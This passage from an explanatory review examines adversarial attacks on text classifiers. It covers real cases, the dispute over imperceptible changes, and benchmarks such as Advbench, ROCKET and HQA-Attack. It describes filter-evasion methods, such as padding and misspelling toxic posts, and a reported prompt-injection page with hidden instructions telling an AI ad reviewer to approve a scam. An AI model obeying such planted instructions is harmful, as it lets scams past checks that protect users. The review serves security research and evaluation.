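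Only the tax fraud clearly meets their definition. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) to pass a facial recognition check, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. They could show the classifier a convincing fake of the right face, so they did not need to search for a subtle change that would make it fail.

The Proofpoint case is the closest to an attack on a text classifier. The researchers noticed that the filter wrote information about its analysis into each email, so recipients could see more than a label. They used this information to train a copy of the model, then used the copy to prepare emails. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because other parts of Proofpoint's system would still have protected its customers.

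The review is weaker evidence that attacks are rare, because Raff and colleagues excluded cases that lacked a second source or relied on human effort alone. For example, they left out Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. These exclusions make sense in a review of algorithmic attacks, but they would also have ruled out most of the phishing pages and Chinese posts.

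More recent records describe attacks on language models used as classifiers. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that the team reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained hidden instructions telling an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions for a language model in content the model will read while doing another task.

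Like a hard-label attacker, the scammer wanted a particular label, but tried to get it by giving the classifier instructions, which didn't require changing the visible advertisement. Unit 42 know of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed advertisement checker, so the page is evidence only of an attempt. It also doesn't show whether the scammer had tested earlier versions.

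Other researchers have started to count hidden instructions across the web. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners and contributors, as well as attackers, can plant them. Some have harmless purposes, such as keeping bots from copying a site, so counts of hidden instructions don't measure how many attacks there are, let alone how many target classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a collection of two to three billion pages a month but left out social media, which contains many of the posts that moderation systems check.

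### Which attacks leave a record

All of this evidence comes from attacks that someone noticed, and some kinds of attack are easier to notice than others. If attackers use tactic i in nᵢ texts, and a share rᵢ of those texts ends up in a record, then the tactic's share of the record is

$$\frac{n_i r_i}{\sum_j n_j r_j}$$

Suppose spammers disguise 1,000 posts with odd characters and another 1,000 with synonyms. If researchers recognise 20 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, they will record 200 posts with odd characters and 10 with synonyms. Odd characters will seem 20 times as popular, although spammers used both equally often.

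The Chinese collection may well have missed insults reworded with ordinary synonyms. A user can report an insult without knowing or caring that its author chose the words to get past a filter. But Jian and colleagues kept only texts that a language model identified as disguised, and an insult reworded with ordinary synonyms would look like any other insult.

User reports also favour certain texts, because readers report posts that they understand and object to. They are unlikely to report a post too heavily disguised to understand, or a gambling advertisement that interests them. The collection therefore provides little evidence about disguises that confuse people or harmful posts that readers welcomed. It also leaves out posts that the platforms blocked, so it can't show how often disguises fail.

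The collection can't show which disguises are most common either, because Jian and colleagues took about 1,000 texts from each category and at most 25 from each group to keep a few frequent patterns from dominating.

There is some reason to think that simple tactics really are more common, since they take less effort. In a 2022 Twitter discussion reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, pointed out that many more prevalent attacks already got past detectors and asked, "why prioritize this one?" Attackers likewise have little reason to build a search algorithm if a blurred logo works. This argument is weaker now that a language model can do the rewriting, as in the simulation by Jian and colleagues, and the attacker no longer has to design an algorithm.

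The phishing study and the Chinese collection contain only finished pages and posts, which don't show how many attempts each one took. Records of complete searches would be better evidence. A platform that keeps blocked posts could look for the series of near-identical versions that a synonym search produces and count the attempts in each.

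## The dispute over whether attacks must be hard to notice

Hard-label attacks use most of their queries to make the altered text resemble the original. Many researchers assume that attackers want this. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says adversarial examples must be imperceptible, meaning that people don't easily notice them. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), argues that texts with invalid words or broken syntax are unlikely to work against a real system because people and grammar checkers easily spot such errors. Yet the disguised posts that users reported on Chinese platforms had all passed moderation, even though many looked odd at first glance.

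### The criticism before it reached text

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made the criticism in a general form, mostly with images in mind. They argued that papers on defences were studying "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. To show what was missing, they sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

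- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker receives an input and may alter it only in ways that people can't detect.
- **Content-preserving change.** The attacker receives an input and may alter it in any way that keeps the content.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that looks genuine.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may submit anything that carries certain content, such as an advertisement.
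- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make altered inputs indistinguishable from the originals, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps attackers, but they can usually do without it. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to evade a copyright detector, because viewers who want to see the fight will tolerate the cropping. An email spammer doesn't start from a given email and can write whatever delivers the advertisement.

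The attacker in hard-label papers receives a text from a dataset and has to stay as close to it as possible. Few people who post on a platform work under this constraint. Their readers never see an earlier version, so they can notice that a text looks strange but not that it was changed. Some attack texts, such as phishing emails and fake reviews, do have to look genuine, but they don't have to resemble any particular earlier text.

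### Four purposes and one method

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) applies the criticism to text. It distinguishes four purposes of adversarial examples: revealing security problems, evaluating how a model handles unusual input, explaining its decisions, and augmenting its training data. It argues that most papers mix these purposes, claiming to reveal security problems but reporting experiments that have little to do with security.

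Testing security and testing robustness require different experiments. In a security test, the researcher plays an outsider who wants something from the system, so the outsider's access and aims determine which attacks are allowed. In a robustness test, a developer who can look inside the model tries to find its errors before users do, and an altered text is useful even if no one would ever want to send it. *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, draws a similar line between adversarial examples as a research problem and as a threat, and says that journalists and policymakers often miss it.

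Chen and colleagues have two main complaints about existing security research. The first is that researchers rarely test attacks on tasks such as detecting fake news or hate speech, which appeared in only three of the 11 attack papers they surveyed. The second is that researchers ignore what attackers want. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and doesn't care how much of the original wording survives. Chen and colleagues therefore rank evasion, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above making small changes and writing in good style. They grant that style matters more for spam and fake news, which work better when they read naturally.

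They recommend the hard-label setting for security research, because they assume that someone trying to get past a hate-speech filter sees only whether the post goes through. But they disagree with hard-label researchers about what the attacker does with those labels.

### Advbench and ROCKET

To supply better tasks, Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench, a collection of ten public datasets for detecting misinformation, fake reviews, toxic comments, spam and sensitive information. Most of these tasks are closer to real attackers' interests than classifying film reviews is, but some are a poor fit. For example, one dataset is for separating satirical articles from ordinary news, but the satire comes from websites that openly declare it, so the writers have no obvious reason to evade a detector.

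Chen and colleagues also built a simple attack called ROCKET, based on real posts, practitioners' experience and earlier research. It adds distracting words to a text and then misspells words at random until the label changes. It needs no synonym lists, sentence encoder or knowledge of language models.

They compared ROCKET with five published attacks against a BERT classifier that returned only labels. Besides TextFooler, these included BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from a language model, and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. The table gives success rates for six of the datasets, with the average number of queries in brackets. DeepWordBug's results are for the stronger of its two settings.

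| Texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 85.4% (22) | 72.4% (19) |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 12.5% (202) | 40.4% (451) | 57.6% (46) | 64.2% (79) |
| Computer-generated reviews | 18.2% (360) | 94.6% (401) | 68.8% (75) | 97.2% (37) |
| Satirical news | 2.9% (1,889) | 30.6% (5,102) | 1.9% (431) | 4.4% (324) |
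| Enron spam | 0.1% (682) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.0% (182) | 6.5% (57) |
| Sensitive emails | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 79.9% (27) | 84.5% (21) |

ROCKET used fewer queries than every word-replacement attack on all ten datasets, but it had the highest success rate on only four. On the two spam datasets, no attack succeeded more than 6.5 percent of the time. Spam is the field with the longest record of real attackers, and the classifier's resistance there shows that a weakness on film reviews may not carry over to other fields.

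The attacks differed most clearly in how well they preserved meaning. Three annotators rated whether the abuse in altered toxic texts had survived, on a scale from 0 to 2. ROCKET's texts averaged 1.98, TextFooler's 0.87 and BERT-Attack's 0.35. In one example, a word-replacement attack called PWWS turned a crude remark about a toaster into "I was all over the bally topographic because the wassailer have breast." The classifier no longer flagged the text as toxic, but most readers would not find it abusive either.

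The comparison puts the five older attacks at a disadvantage because they were designed to use confidence scores, and Chen and colleagues gave them only labels, as Ye and colleagues had done with TextFooler and TextBugger. Chen and colleagues did not test an attack designed for labels, such as the genetic attack or TextHoaxer. The results therefore support the claim that simple misspellings work well without scores, but they don't show that ROCKET beats the best hard-label attacks.

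ROCKET is also less realistic in one respect than Chen and colleagues suggest. It appended 180 copies of the word "peace" to toxic texts. This adds more than a thousand characters to offensive tweets that average 14 words, when Twitter's ordinary limit in 2022 was 280 characters. A platform could also delete repeated words before classifying a post. Chen and colleagues tested a defence built to detect unusual word substitutions, which helps explain why it restored the correct label to 85 percent of the tweets on which TextFooler had succeeded but only 13 percent of those on which ROCKET had.

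### The reply in HQA-Attack

Liu and colleagues answer the criticism in Appendix K of the HQA-Attack paper. They concede that it "may be reasonable in security" but say it doesn't apply to data augmentation, evaluation or explanation. They describe their goal as assessing and improving the robustness of models. They argue that a black-box attack gives a more accurate evaluation because it approximates the conditions of a real attacker, and that developers then use the resulting examples to make the model more robust.

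This reply is partly right. If the original label still fits the altered text but the classifier changes its answer, the classifier has made a mistake, regardless of who found the text or why. The label is more likely to still fit if the altered text closely resembles the original. Stronger attackers could use the same text, so the result applies to them too.

The appeal to an attacker's conditions is harder to defend because it brings back the security argument that the reply had set aside. Liu and colleagues admit that this step overlaps with security, and the overlap is large. The paper justifies the hard-label setting by what real APIs supposedly hide, and the live test on Google and Alibaba is meant to show effectiveness "in real applications". These arguments are much weaker if the purpose is to help developers, who have their own model's parameters and scores. Chen and colleagues make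 this point, writing that the method should have white-box access when adversarial examples serve to improve the model at hand.

A developer could still have reason to use a hard-label attack, either to test a classifier that it rents and can't inspect or to test one whose gradients are misleading. But these reasons apply only in particular situations, and neither depends on what criminals can see.

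Liu and colleagues attack models hardened with other researchers' methods, but they report no experiment in which they retrain a model on HQA-Attack's own examples, so the claim that these examples improve robustness is untested in their paper.

Researchers disagree about which purpose requires inconspicuous changes. According to the 2019 survey, visible errors are acceptable if the examples serve only to harden a model, but practical attacks must be subtle. Liu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, and Chen and colleagues agree with them that keeping changes small matters for training data. The disagreement is partly about what training is for. A model that will have to classify misspelled abuse should probably be trained on some, but a text whose meaning has changed teaches the model the wrong label, however natural the text looks.

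### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

The quality of the altered texts matters more when the argument is about robustness rather than security. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked the output of two synonym attacks, TextFooler and an older genetic attack that uses the classifier's scores. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

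In one successful attack, TextFooler changed a film review's phrase "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but many readers would also have judged the altered version negative. An automatic grammar checker found new errors in 38 percent of the altered texts. People shown a mix of real and altered short reviews told them apart 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

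Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules for acceptable changes. Based on human ratings, they raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9 and set the minimum between the original and altered sentences at 0.98. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error.

| | Short film reviews | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
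| Meaning preserved, original rules | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.05 |
| Meaning preserved, strict rules | 4.18 | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Success rate, original rules | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Success rate, strict rules | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points across these datasets and two others. Removing the minimum similarity between words raised success on short reviews from 10.6 to 52.9 percent, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6 percent. Under the strict rules, replacing TextFooler's search with the older attack's genetic algorithm raised success on short reviews only to 12.0 percent and took over 160 times as many queries.

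Some of the attacks ruled out by the strict threshold may have preserved the meaning, because such a threshold also rejects good synonyms that score badly. The true success rate for valid texts therefore lies between the two sets of figures. Even so, most of the apparent weakness of these classifiers depended on rules that people, on average, would not have accepted.

Morris and colleagues also tested the training argument by adding TextFooler's examples to a BERT model's training data. They found no significant gain in robustness, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly. The examples made under strict rules didn't improve robustness either, but they didn't reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues had reported a gain from TextFooler's examples, so the evidence is mixed, and researchers can't assume the benefit that Appendix K describes.

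Later studies of word substitution mostly agree with Morris and colleagues. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the new words preserved the meaning, for every attack in the study and whether or not they saw the surrounding sentence. One common source of replacement words is a set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that only a tiny fraction of a word's neighbours in this space are real synonyms. HQA-Attack takes its 50 "synonyms" per word from vectors of this kind.

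The hard-label attacks do somewhat better when people judge a text's label instead of its meaning. Volunteers gave the original label to most of HQA-Attack's short reviews and to 88.6 percent of its IMDB reviews. The label is arguably the right thing to judge in a robustness test, since a review can lose a detail and still be favourable. By that standard, most of HQA-Attack's texts are valid. But LBA did considerably worse with its own volunteers on short reviews in 2026, so the problem remains.

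### Why a similarity score is a poor substitute

Researchers use automatic scores because asking people is slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* points out. These scores can fail by not matching human readers' judgments of meaning, or by measuring something the attacker doesn't want.

The sentence encoder that TextFooler and HQA-Attack use has a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs. This is good enough to compare large groups of ordinary sentences, but an attack searches through many altered texts for the one with the highest score, which favours texts that the encoder overrates. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples in general with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, and the law also applies to measures of an attack's quality.

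Liu and colleagues measure fluency by perplexity, which is lower when text is easier for a language model to predict. In an extreme case, ROCKET added an average of 45 grammatical errors to each offensive tweet, yet the tweets' perplexity fell by 98 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the language model had learned from informal writing that resembles ROCKET's output. Repetition seems likelier, because after a few copies of "peace" the next one is easy to predict. On fake reviews, where ROCKET added only 11 words, perplexity rose.

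Even a perfect measure of similarity would not capture what an abusive commenter wants. Take the invented insult "You are a pathetic liar". Replacing "liar" with "lawyer" changes a single word but removes the accusation. "Even Pinocchio would be ashamed of you" shares only the word "you" with the original, and the accusation survives. The aim that Chen and colleagues ascribe to attackers could be written as

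$$\text{find any } x' \text{ such that } f(x') = \text{allow} \ \text{ and } \ M(x') = 1$$

where M is 1 if readers still receive the harmful message. The original text x doesn't appear in the condition. An attacker with this aim can stop at the first text that passes and can still be understood. M is difficult to compute, which is why Chen and colleagues needed annotators, and what counts as the message differs from task to task.

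### Constrained attackers and worst cases

Apruzzese and colleagues warn that it is unrealistic to imagine a very constrained attacker using a sophisticated strategy if simpler means would reach the same goal. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. Researchers have designed altered signs that fool a self-driving car's vision system, but someone who wants the car to miss the sign can knock it over.

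Some of the hard-label attacker's constraints can come from the platform, which may hide its scores and limit the number of attempts. Researchers add others that no platform imposes, requiring the attacker to replace words only with synonyms, keep the sentence structure and stay close to a first draft. The warning mainly concerns these added constraints, because an attacker who can misspell a word or use innuendo has little reason to follow them.

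There are good reasons to study difficult attacks before anyone uses them. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out powerful adversaries in the future, and a defender who waits for evidence of them may suffer damage first. Simple attacks may also stop working. If a platform starts to correct misspellings, as in the spelling-checker test of TextBugger, rewording becomes more attractive to attackers. Sophisticated attacks also become cheaper once researchers publish the code. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos said in 2022 that optimising an adversarial example "is not the expensive part". He thought the expensive part was building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable pattern, and language models have probably made that cheaper since then.

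This argument favours giving the attacker more freedom than hard-label papers usually do. A worst-case attacker would combine synonyms with misspellings, paraphrases and any other changes that readers can follow. Restrictions can lower the best achievable success rate but never raise it, so a platform that tests its filter with synonyms alone will tend to underestimate the danger. Some restriction is necessary, because otherwise a harmless greeting would count as a successful attack, but requiring the text to keep its harmful message is enough to rule that out.

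Some later work separates security from robustness testing more carefully. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025) addresses a security task, detecting propaganda, false claims and rumours. It uses a language model to rephrase the texts and limits the number of queries to simulate content moderation. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) proposes a separate framework for robustness testing that centres on the model under test. It lists impractical protocols and invalid adversarial examples among the faults of existing evaluations.

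Gilmer and colleagues suggest a compromise in which security researchers may study hypothetical threats but should favour realistic ones. Anyone who adopts a set of rules on security grounds should also give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would have to follow them. For synonym substitution, the example might be someone whose comments pass through a spelling corrector and a filter for coded insults before they reach the classifier. Few papers on hard-label attacks describe such an attacker.
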